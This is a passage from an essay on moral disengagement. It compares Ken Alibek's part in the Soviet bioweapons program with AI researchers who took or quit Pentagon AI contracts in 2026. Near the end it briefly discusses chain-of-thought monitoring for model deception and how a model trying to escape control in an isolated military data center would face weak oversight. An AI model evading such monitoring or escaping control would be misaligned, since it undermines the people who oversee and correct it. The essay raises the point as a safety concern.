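Alibek joined the program in 1975, after military medical school. He was one of ten or fifteen young officers sent to Omutninsk, a remote site that officially made pesticides. KGB instructors gave them forms describing the work as top-secret research for defensive purposes, then met with them one at a time. Alibek's instructor told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty prohibiting biological weapons, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying."

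Alibek earnestly agreed. Teachers and officers had told him for years that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country, and he found it easy to believe that Soviet survival depended on "matching their duplicity." He writes that those five minutes were the only time in his career that an official raised a question of ethics.

The officer's statement is attribution of blame, because he held the Americans responsible for a Soviet violation. Alibek concluded from it that his country needed the weapons to survive, which is moral justification. Fritz Haber used the same combination on Otto Hahn, but Haber's claim about French gas was at least partly true, while the KGB officer offered no evidence. The officer answered only the legal objection and did not discuss what the weapons would do to people. Like Richard Feynman at Los Alamos, Alibek had an answer from the start and little reason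 to look for another.

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had also attended KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings biased and thought they were a crude appeal to patriotic duty. People with no better information than Alibek could therefore doubt the story. But these skeptics also worked in the program, so scientists did not have to believe in an American program to take part.

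### A doctor's protest and a failed escape

The recruits at Omutninsk argued about their work over drinks in the town's only restaurant. Some were proud to share in a state secret, while the idea of turning diseases into weapons repelled others. Vladimir Rumyantsev, who had studied medicine with Alibek, became depressed and drank heavily. "Kan, we're doctors!" he once said to Alibek. "How can we do this?"

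Alibek had sworn an oath to do no harm, but he loved laboratory work and could not reconcile the pleasure it gave him with the knowledge that his results could kill people. He could still see this conflict, so he had not yet morally disengaged.

After about four months, Alibek tried to leave. He traveled five hours by train to post a letter to his father, a decorated veteran, hoping that the KGB would not intercept it. In it he asked his father to request that the minister of defense, Marshal Andrei Grechko, transfer him on the ground that an old soldier needed his son near home. Grechko politely refused, saying that Alibek had been chosen for very important work. Alibek felt trapped at first but soon became proud and a little flattered. He reasoned that if the minister thought him irreplaceable, "who was I to argue with him?"

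In that remark, Alibek displaces responsibility by treating the minister's wish as settling the matter. The letter also gave him self-approval, which Bandura associates more with moral justification than with obedience. Being told he was irreplaceable made Alibek feel important, whether or not the cause was good.

The rest of his training closely fits Bandura's account of gradual disengagement. The recruits practiced with harmless bacteria and scrubbed floors before handling dangerous organisms. In 1976 Alibek and Rumyantsev moved to a site in Siberia and built a laboratory there. Alibek soon forgot what he called his "crisis of conscience." The first disease they worked on there had caused his father years of severe pain. Even this did not bring the crisis back, perhaps because he associated the disease with natural illness and not with people he might harm. Their results pleased Moscow,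 Alibek was promoted, and nobody in the original group left the program.

### "Products" for "the Customer"

By 1988, Alibek was helping to plan how the military would use the weapons. He describes a meeting at army headquarters where a general announced that the leadership had decided to arm long-range missiles with disease agents. Three colonels needed to know how long the preparations would take, and Alibek worked out an answer on his notepad that pleased them. During a break, they smoked and joked about Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Alibek writes that he doesn't "remember giving a moment's thought" to the fact that they had just sketched out a plan to kill millions of people.

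Alibek and his colleagues called their finished weapons "products" and the Ministry of Defense "the Customer." This euphemistic labeling, which resembles the arms dealer Frank Terpil's talk of "consumer needs," made the weapons program sound like an ordinary business. The terms may also have helped keep the program secret, but the staff used them with people who knew what the products were.

Alibek did not ask which cities the missiles would hit. New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up at later meetings, but to him they were "abstract concepts." He failed to think of the people in those cities as people, though he did not hate them, which is the milder form of dehumanization. He also ignored what the weapons would do when they arrived, which is distortion of consequences. The division of labor also made moral disengagement easier. Biopreparat concentrated on research and paid little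 attention to deployment, while the colonels dealt with the missiles and could leave the biology to Alibek.

Nobody in Alibek's account of the meeting justified the plan by referring to American biological weapons. When an interviewer in FRONTLINE's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* asked him why Soviet scientists had tried to make an already effective weapon more sophisticated, he again did not mention an American equivalent, and answered that it was "just a logic of developing weapons." The KGB's story may have helped bring recruits into the program, but the work then continued without frequent reminders of it.

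### Looking for American weapons

In December 1991, Alibek had a chance to check the story himself. The Soviet Union had let American and British inspectors visit some of its facilities in January, with Alibek as their reluctant host, and now a Soviet delegation was to visit four American sites. Alibek had directed the concealment of the Soviet program since 1988, so he knew how a government might hide one. But by this time he was pressing to close the program. After the failed coup in August, he had told his department heads to destroy their instructions for making weapons.

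Before the trip, a military intelligence officer showed the delegates satellite photographs of suspicious American buildings. Alibek was stunned, because he had been second in command at Biopreparat for more than three years and had never seen this evidence. He did not regret trying to close the program, but the photographs made its old justification seem plausible again, and he began to wonder whether his superior, General Yuri Kalinin, had been right to preserve its capacity.

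According to Alibek, Kalinin told another delegate, Grigory Shcherbakov, to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons," whatever he saw there. Alibek told FRONTLINE that General Valentin Yevstigneyev gave a similar order and threatened to fire subordinates who failed to find evidence. Alibek is the only source for both orders, and he heard about Kalinin's only from Shcherbakov.

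At Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the center of the American program, the delegates insisted on seeing a round building that intelligence officers had identified as a possible test chamber. They found a pile of gray powder inside, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles. In Arkansas, a third climbed a water tower.

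The buildings at Dugway, a testing ground in Utah, alarmed Alibek because they resembled a Soviet plant he knew. But the doors were rusty, paint was peeling from the walls, and the huge rooms held only about a dozen technicians. At Pine Bluff, the former weapons plant in Arkansas, he picked up a dusty notebook with entries from 1973. He concluded that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons, but a colonel on the same trip thought what they had seen was "just eyewash."

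The two men disagreed about what a hidden program would look like. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this mattered so much:

odds of a hidden program after the visit = odds before × (chance of seeing this if a program is hidden ÷ chance of seeing this if there is none)

If someone expects a well-hidden program to look exactly like no program, the fraction in parentheses is 1 and no visit can change their odds. At first, Alibek reasoned in much this way and took the Americans' easy answers as a sign of rehearsal. The deputy commander at Fort Detrick had in fact made his managers practice answering skeptical visitors. Alibek was persuaded by the dust, the rust and the old notebook, which would have been much harder to stage than a friendly answer.

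Back in Moscow, Kalinin and Shcherbakov claimed in a summary attached to the delegation's report that its observations proved an American weapons program existed. The military directorate recommended continuing offensive research. Alibek calls this the last straw, and he resigned from Biopreparat early in 1992.

### What one false belief could justify

Alibek later decided that "we were the victims of our own gullibility." He came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had known all along that the United States had no serious program after 1969, and had kept up the fiction of one to give their scientists a sense of urgency. He argues that Soviet intelligence was excellent and had found no real evidence. But the Americans had also given it false evidence, so some of the people who spread the fiction may have believed it. Kalinin's behavior after the visit better supports Alibek's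 view, because he wanted the same conclusion whatever the delegates found. But even Kalinin may have believed that the Americans had hidden the program somewhere else.

The belief that the Americans were cheating made a treaty violation look like self-defense, shifted blame to the enemy, and explained why the scientists could not discuss the matter openly. Because this justification depended on a single fact, one good piece of evidence could have overturned it, but the program's secrecy kept the scientists from looking for it. They couldn't inspect American laboratories, ask to see the intelligence, or compare notes with outsiders, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have told them whether the Americans were cheating.

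Bill Patrick, Alibek's American counterpart, was in charge of developing biological weapons at Fort Detrick until 1969, before the treaty. In NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*, he recalls that he did the work "without any qualms" and that he and his colleagues considered it patriotic, because the United States needed the weapons in case an enemy used them first. But he told Alibek that the Americans had known "absolutely nothing" about the Soviet program. Neither man had the evidence to know that Patrick was right about facing a dangerous rival and that Alibek, from the time he joined, was wrong about it. British officials suspected throughout the 1980s that the Soviet program existed, but the intelligence officer Christopher Davis told PBS that they could not confirm this until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

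Even if the Americans had been cheating, it would not follow that the Soviet Union needed the same weapons. It already had thousands of nuclear missiles to deter an attack, as The New York Review of Books points out, and biological weapons would not have protected Soviet citizens from disease. Vaccines, treatments and a public accusation would have been more direct responses. The KGB's briefing therefore relied on the unstated assumption that a rival's cheating entitles a country to cheat in the same way. A scientist could have questioned that assumption without any intelligence about the United States.

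### Other witnesses and disputed claims

Alibek's colleagues and later historians support some parts of his story and dispute others.

| Alibek's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| KGB officers said that the Americans were cheating | Scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas remembered the same claim |
| The program was enormous | Members of the 1991 inspection team told The New York Review of Books that he did not exaggerate its scale |
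| Some plants could produce very large quantities | A British inspector and other experts thought some of his figures were too high or misleading |
| Planners prepared to put disease agents on large multiple-warhead missiles | Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody completed or tested such a system |
| Soviet leaders knew that the American threat was false | Historians have not settled what the leaders believed |

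The inspectors also said that the book contained many inaccuracies. Most of the disputed claims concern what the weapons could do, and errors there do not show that Alibek invented his motives. The dispute about the missiles matters more, because the meeting at army headquarters is the book's best example of moral disengagement. The army may have discussed a system that it never finished, and Alibek's indifference to the intended victims would then be just as revealing. But the scene opens a book for American readers and names American cities, so Alibek and Handelman had good reason to make it vivid.

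Vladimir Pasechnik, a physicist whose defection to Britain in 1989 confirmed British suspicions about the program, became director of a new Biopreparat institute in Leningrad in 1974. The obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* reports that he thought at the time that the work was entirely civilian. Another, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, reports that he told interviewers he had no idea his work violated the treaty. The Spectator (1993), which published his first interview, described his institute as one of several that the Soviet government had set up to get around the treaty.

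Pasechnik could plausibly not have known that the research was offensive when he became director in 1974, especially under such strict compartmentalization, but it is much harder to believe that he did not know throughout his fifteen years running the institute. He may have accepted the official description of the research as defensive, or he may have played down what he knew after he defected. Either would be closer to distortion of consequences than to the attribution of blame in Alibek's briefing. Ignorance would also have been easier for him to admit, because a person who did not know has little to be ashamed of. Alibek's account is less flattering to himself, which makes it more credible on this point.

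Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, stayed in Russia and published a memoir, *Biowarrior* (Domaradskij and Orent, 2003). He calls himself an "inconvenient man" because he often clashed with government and military officials. This shows that a scientist could argue with superiors and survive, though such arguments were not necessarily objections to the weapons. Zilinskas cites Domaradskij's recollection that some defense officials in the late 1960s thought the biological program was ineffective, and unnecessary given the country's nuclear strength. The case for the program was therefore open to dispute inside the Soviet government, even if few scientists heard the debate.

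Some scientists in the program had contact with the West. MIT Technology Review reports that Sergei Popov, a geneticist, read the latest English-language research as a student, joined Biopreparat after finishing his doctorate in 1976, and spent six months in Cambridge in 1979. He then rose to head a department that worked on genetically engineered weapons. The Western scientists he met could not have told him whether the United States had a secret program. But he had seen more of the West than most of his colleagues, and he still went on to work on weapons.

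### Fear, privilege and coercion

Alibek may have joined and stayed for reasons that had little to do with the American threat, such as coercion. He feared confronting the KGB, and refusing an assignment in a secret military program was dangerous. The New York Review of Books retells his story of an engineer named Markin, who retired to the countryside and later drowned. When Alibek asked whether Markin had been murdered, a KGB commander brushed the question aside.

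Coercion helps explain why Alibek did not leave in 1975, but not how hard he worked afterwards. He improved production methods, waited excitedly for test results and told NOVA that he had been "a little disappointed" when the plant he ran fell short of his target. In the same interview, he said that he had tried to escape but "was not able to do this." That accurately describes the letter to Grechko, but it omits his ambition over the next sixteen years.

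Alibek's ambition and his pride in the work seem to have come more from privilege, status and skill than from defending his country. By his late thirties, he earned as much as a government minister and had a driver and bodyguards. He was a Kazakh, and few non-Russians could hope to reach such a position. He also enjoyed research, and he and his colleagues saw themselves as "high priests of a secret cult."

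Alibek's fear of the Americans is harder to assess. He told FRONTLINE that before the visit he had "strongly believed" in an American program, but he writes in his memoir that by late 1991 he was no longer as dismissive of American biological warfare efforts as he had been. He could have believed that the program existed and still thought it a poor one, but then he would not have felt that his country was in mortal danger. He probably wanted to do the work because of privilege and curiosity, and the American threat made it acceptable to him.

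### Alibek and the four questions

Alibek held a standard that his work violated. He cites the physician's oath, and his attempt to leave suggests that it mattered to him. The New York Review of Books calls him "a technocrat pure and simple" and claims that the purpose of his work never occurred to him. This describes Alibek fairly well as a colonel in 1988, but it is too harsh on him as a young man at Omutninsk. His standard was narrow, however. In the NOVA interview, he said that he had been wrong to do the work because he was a doctor, but that he could not accuse a chemist or biologist who had taken no such oath.

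For sixteen years, he did not check whether the threat was real. In 1975 he could hardly have done so, but from 1988 he was senior enough to at least ask for evidence. He deserves some credit for insisting on joining the delegation to the United States and for changing his mind there when some of his colleagues did not.

His departure soon after the visit is weaker evidence than it seems that the threat had been a real reason for the work. He had already turned against the program, and his letter of resignation from the army had been in Kalinin's safe since the August coup. The Soviet Union had also collapsed, leaving him a foreigner in Russia with good prospects in private business. The visit probably settled a decision he had been moving toward for other reasons. He also may not have been completely convinced that the American program had ended. He told NOVA that he was still "not absolutely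 sure" of it when he first met Patrick, after his defection.

Kalinin fails the third question much more clearly than Alibek does. When the evidence for the threat disappeared, he kept the program and changed the evidence. But this judgment depends on Alibek's account, and Alibek despised him. Kalinin's own account is missing.

No records from the time are available to test these accounts. Zilinskas writes that all Soviet documents on the offensive program remain classified, and the Russian government has returned to denying that the program existed. By the time *Biohazard* appeared, Alibek was working on defenses against biological weapons, and a frightening Soviet program made his expertise more valuable. This is a good reason to be careful with his claims about the weapons, but it would not have led him to invent the polite letter from Grechko or his pride in it.

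## AI researchers who work on, or refuse, defense projects

No memoir comparable to Ken Alibek's or Andrei Sakharov's seems to have come out of a secret state AI project. The evidence is what AI researchers say publicly in surveys, blog posts, company statements and resignation letters. Most of it dates from 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for classified work. Hindsight has not yet shaped these statements, but they come mainly from people defending a contract and people who quit over one. In *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest*, published by the Israeli outlet ynet, Wolman (2026) reports that staff fear criticism will damage their careers.

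### A survey from 2019

In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers about military work (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered. Each respondent rated two of three military uses of AI on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

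| Other researchers' work on | Strongly opposed | Average | Opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Most respondents objected to particular uses, not to all work for the armed forces. If their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent of them said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly.

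The researchers also seemed less worried about a rival than the American public. On average, they rated the importance of managing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3, the lowest score for any of 13 issues, while the public rated it at 2.52. Zhang and colleagues caution that respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. The question is also ambiguous, because the risk could come from China or from the race itself.

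These answers are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents gave them before companies were selling general-purpose language models to armed forces, and academics were more likely than others to reply. Today, employees of a few companies make most of the decisions about whether to work on defense projects.

### From pledges to contracts

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, has said that the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Turner describes what happened to that promise in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018, Hassabis and other senior researchers pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That year, Google published principles that excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It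 removed both prohibitions in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

A year later the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed an agreement hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). News of a classified deal with Google followed in April. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

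### The case for defense work

The 2025 post gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason for dropping Google's ban, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Hassabis also argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. This is moral justification based on a very general version of the rival-threat narrative. Unlike the threat of a German bomb, which Joseph Rotblat feared, a competition for leadership lasts as long as anyone else is developing AI.

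Hassabis is a less clear case of disengagement, because he may simply have changed his mind about weapons. But he told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles." Turner objects that this can't be true, since Hassabis had just announced the changes. On a generous reading, Hassabis meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms and had dropped only the specific bans. But a standard that loose offers little protection, because a person who decides each case on its merits can hardly break it. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman.

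OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names the rival slightly more directly. The company argued that the American military needs strong models because of "growing threats from potential adversaries" who are building AI into their own systems. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. The first reason is again moral justification, and it is plausible, though the company offered no evidence for it in the statement. A corporate announcement reveals little about anyone's conscience, but it gives employees a justification they can use, as the KGB's briefing about American cheating gave Soviet recruits one.

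Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, made a more careful case in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), published a few days after the deal. He would have preferred that AI companies work on science, health care and education before weapons or spying, and that another company do any such work that had to be done. His main fear was that a government could use AI to watch its own citizens. But he thought the deal could do some good, because the publicity gave the industry a chance to measure and track that danger as it does the risk of bioweapons. He warned that it was too soon to declare victory. He also wrote that the models might one day help people choose targets, which he called "a very heavy burden."

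Barak also argued that the threat did not justify everything, since the United States has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a bigger military budget than China and Russia combined, so Americans need not give up their privacy for protection. Few of the weapons scientists in earlier programs used facts about the rival to limit what they would do. Barak's position is reasoned, because he named the possible harm plainly and said what would prove him wrong. One reader of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* thought he placed too much faith in the Pentagon's good intentions. That is a disagreement about evidence, and Barak could be mistaken without being morally disengaged. The weakest point in his post is the phrase "if someone has to do it," because he doesn't explain why anyone has to.

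The case for taking part in defense work is stronger for AI than it was for nerve gas or anthrax. Devitt (2022), a researcher on military AI, argues that well-designed systems could help soldiers recognize civilians and obey the laws of war, although her main concern is that badly designed ones will push people into decisions they can't properly judge. An AI company can also allow some uses of a model and refuse others, whereas the Los Alamos physicists could not deliver a bomb that worked only against some targets. Even critics of the defense contracts accept part of the case. The terms Alex Turner drafted for Google, for example, would have allowed missile defense.

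The evidence is mixed on whether researchers can secure such conditions. Ninety-six OpenAI employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon's demands before the company's deal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*. After the deal, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the original language had left legitimate questions, as quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses", a claim that people with access to the system can check.

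### "Lawful use" and "only API access"

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes," but forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. An engineer who relies on this wording leaves the moral judgment to the government, which is displacement of responsibility. Relying on the law is often reasonable, since engineers are not judges and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide on defense. But the Pentagon itself writes some of the rules that limit its use of the models. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen its limits, and that its models run only in the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

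Google's terms appear weaker. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the contract states only that the military "should not" use the AI for certain purposes, which binds nobody. He had warned colleagues beforehand about the word "lawful," arguing that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind and that the Pentagon considered its strikes off Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people, legal.

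Managers reassured Turner that the military would have "only API access." An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Normally the requests go to the company's own computers, where it can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers in an isolated military data center and sees nothing of what happens there. If he is right, the phrase is accurate but works as euphemistic labeling, because it implies supervision that does not exist. But he is the only source for the remark and does not know how the system is built.

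Under such an arrangement, researchers would not learn whether their model had helped to kill anyone. Compartmentalization also kept the Los Alamos scientists ignorant of targets, but the Army imposed it, whereas an AI company accepts it by contract. Turner writes, "A blindfold does not absolve responsibility." Devitt holds that people who lack information are not to blame for what they do unless their own actions kept them from being informed. By that standard, the executives who signed the contract are more to blame than engineers who had no say in its terms. An engineer who is relieved not to know would still be distorting the consequences.

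### The people who left

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, she wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." She added that the company had rushed the announcement before defining any guardrails, according to The News' *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). Kalinowski therefore accepted the general justification for defense work but denied that it covered the Pentagon deal. Her position is also a reasoned one, fairly close to Barak's, although he stayed.

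René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, wrote, "Management has lost its moral compass." Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that Mayrhofer had come to see leaving as unavoidable.

Turner campaigned for months before he left on June 9. After federal agents shot two people dead in January, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He then tried to prevent the Pentagon deal. He collected about 250 signatures, wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and took them to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and to Hassabis. When he was frightened, he thought of the shootings, and a reminder on his phone regularly showed a photograph of Alex Pretti, one of the dead. Bandura and his colleagues found in 1975 that people punish less harshly when they see the recipients as human, and Turner was in effect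 applying this finding to himself.

Turner's reply to the argument about China resembles the one available to Soviet biologists. He writes that even if democracies will lose to authoritarian states unless they adopt autonomous weapons, a company need not give the Pentagon everything it demands, because it could supply the uses that help against a rival and refuse the rest. The threat from a rival may thus justify some military work and still be an excuse for a particular contract. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its own models. He thinks Google could then have refused the contract, and that a second refusal after Anthropic's would have encouraged the rest of the industry.

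Turner also rejects the argument for keeping "a seat at the table," which Hassabis had made to his biographer. He asks when safety-minded executives would ever win a binding provision if they could not win one in this contract. Sakharov gave a similar reason for staying at the Installation, but he could point to his part in the test ban treaty. Turner's question is fair, but he infers too much from the result when he guesses that Dean never threatened to resign because the terms would otherwise have been better. Dean could have fought hard and still lost. Turner acknowledges that Google's withdrawal from the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, counts in the company's favor.

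Turner's motives were mixed, as Rotblat's were. On January 1, before the shootings and the Pentagon's ultimatum, he had recorded a forecast of whether he would leave DeepMind that year. By February he was wondering whether he could do better safety research elsewhere, and he thinks that without the contract he would have stayed only a few more months. The contract seems to have been part of his reason for leaving and to have determined when he left. Still, he gave up a well-paid job without taking another, and had refused to talk to recruiters from OpenAI's safety team.

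*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, not on military projects. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to the Israeli military. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holidays, and she resigned in October. She objected to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war." She went further in her farewell letter, writing that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world would do more harm than good.

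Bandura describes people who move by small steps from tolerable acts to terrible ones. Liguori's case suggests another route, in which the researcher's task stays the same while the employer finds new customers for the work. The researcher never reaches a point of agreeing to help with weapons, unlike Otto Hahn, who did so in his talk with Fritz Haber. Liguori noticed the change anyway, and presumably most of her colleagues have too, though what they concluded is unknown.

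In July, Turner knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left Google over the deal. Dean left in August, consistent with the pledge he had signed in 2018, but he gave no public sign that the Pentagon was the reason. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that by October the BBC had spoken to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to. These departures are few compared with the 31 percent who had told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign or threaten to. The comparison is rough, since the survey asked specifically about autonomous weapons and some employees may have made threats in private. Even so, people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they do when their own job is at stake.

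### Bandura's theory applied to AI developers

Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, gives psychological reasons for this gap. People tend to overestimate how well they will live up to their ideals, which psychologists call a behavioral forecasting error. He also applies moral disengagement to AI researchers and managers, and thinks the complexity of AI makes diffusion of responsibility especially likely. His remedy is prudence, by which he means knowing one's own biases well enough to catch them. His argument is conceptual and includes no data on developers. His list of disengagement techniques leaves out dehumanization and attribution of blame, the two that concern the victim. He wrote about AI ethics in general, where there is usually no enemy, so anyone applying the list to defense work would need to add both.

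Two empirical studies are relevant but do not test the theory. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports interviews with AI practitioners about bias. Several described exhaustion from arguing for fairness in organizations that rewarded speed and performance, and the study concludes that repeated conflicts like these lead to "disengagement, resignation, or rationalization." It explains these reactions by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, and seems to use "disengagement" in the everyday sense of losing interest. This differs from moral disengagement because someone who is worn out may stop objecting but still feel guilty.

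The other study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored effects on society. This could help explain why Zhang's respondents minded surveillance so much less than weapons. If so, distortion of consequences should be easiest for the uses Barak most feared, because mass surveillance harms people without visibly injuring them.

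### How AI work differs from work on bombs and germs

AI research has several features that the earlier weapons programs lacked or had to a lesser degree. Their effect on moral disengagement has been inferred from Bandura's theory and the historical cases, not measured.

The harm from AI is disputed, and much of it lies in the future. Physicists in 1945 agreed that the bomb would destroy a city, even when they disagreed about using it, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems could escape human control and how likely that is. This makes distortion of consequences easier, since a researcher who wants to dismiss the danger can find a respected colleague who does. It also makes distortion harder to identify, because many who dismiss the danger do so honestly. The best sign of it is probably that a researcher is skeptical about the danger of AI but not about the threat from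 the rival. Military uses already under way leave less room for doubt, and Liguori resigned over those rather than over the fear that AI might turn against humanity.

Most of the tasks also have civilian uses. A researcher who improves a model's reasoning helps both hospitals and armies, and can truthfully describe the work without mentioning either. Euphemistic labeling takes no effort, because "a general-purpose model" is an accurate name. Diffusion of responsibility is also easier, since thousands of people contribute to a model and none of them builds the weapon. The model's civilian benefits can serve as a moral justification for all of the work. However, AI researchers can usually leave defense work for a similar civilian job, which Alibek could not do at Biopreparat. This weakens any claim that circumstances left them no choice. Staff at civilian laboratories can also argue, sign letters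 and compare notes, at least until the work requires a security clearance.

Loss of control would harm the researcher's own side as well as the enemy. Dehumanization and attribution of blame should therefore help less than they did with bombs, since the possible victims include the researcher's family, whom nobody can treat as an abstraction or hold at fault. Advantageous comparison also becomes more difficult. The claim that a weapon is safer in our hands than in theirs assumes that it stays in somebody's hands. Suppose that racing a rival lowers the chance that the rival will dominate by *a* and raises the chance of losing control by *b*. If *R* is the harm from the rival's dominance and *L* the harm from losing control, racing is worthwhile only if

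*aR* > *bL*

A researcher who thinks losing control of AI would be at least as bad as domination by a rival can justify racing only by believing that it reduces the risk of domination by more than it increases the risk of losing control. The rival-threat narrative usually includes only the risk of domination and how bad it would be. Researchers also have a strong motive to believe that racing adds almost no risk of losing control, so the pressure may shift from dehumanizing or blaming victims to distorting the consequences. A scientist can also argue that a careful country must win the race because a rival would be careless. That could be true, but it needs evidence about both countries' safety work.

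Secret military use may raise *b*. Turner points out that companies rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, to detect deception. An isolated military data center would by default have no staff trained to do this, and a model that tried to escape control there would face weak oversight and be near valuable systems. The objection applies less to OpenAI, which keeps its own safeguards in place and involves safety researchers with security clearances. It would apply fully to a project that cut itself off from outside specialists.

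AI agents now do part of the research, though people still choose the tasks and do much of the work. Delegating to agents should make diffusion of responsibility easier. Like Bandura's prison guard, a researcher could say that someone else did the dangerous part, in this case an agent, which will not dispute it or testify later. The claim that refusing changes nothing would also become truer, because an agent could take over many of the tasks that a person turned down. Barak argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of obedient officials, some of whom leaked or refused, while AI agents given one narrow task at a time might do neither. He had tax inspectors in mind, but the argument applies equally to a weapons laboratory.

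Agents can also have the opposite effect, depending on how a project uses them. If they do the small tasks, fewer people remain, and each directs a larger part of the project. Someone who sets the goals for a hundred agents can't plausibly claim to be a minor technician who never saw the purpose of the work. Such people would also be hard to replace. Turner reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred departing engineers but perhaps not ten of its stars, and he staked his campaign on one star. The few researchers left in charge of the agents would have more power to stop a project than most of the scientists at Los Alamos had, and less reason to think refusing would make no difference.
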